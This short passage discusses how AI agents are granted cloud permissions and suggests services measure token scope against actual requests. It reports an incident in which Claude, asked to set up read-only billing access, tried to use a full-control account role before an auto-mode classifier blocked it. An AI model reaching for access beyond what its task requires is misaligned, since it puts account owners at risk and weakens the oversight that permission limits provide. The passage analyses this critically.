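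Auto mode's classifier adds some friction today, but for the agent rather than the service. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the attempt. The block protected the account but did not burden the cloud provider, so it gave the provider no reason to make the narrower role easier to find.

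Services could measure any change from their own records by comparing the permissions on agents' tokens with the requests made under them. If pressure on developers were working, new tokens would grant less access each year while agents still completed as much work.
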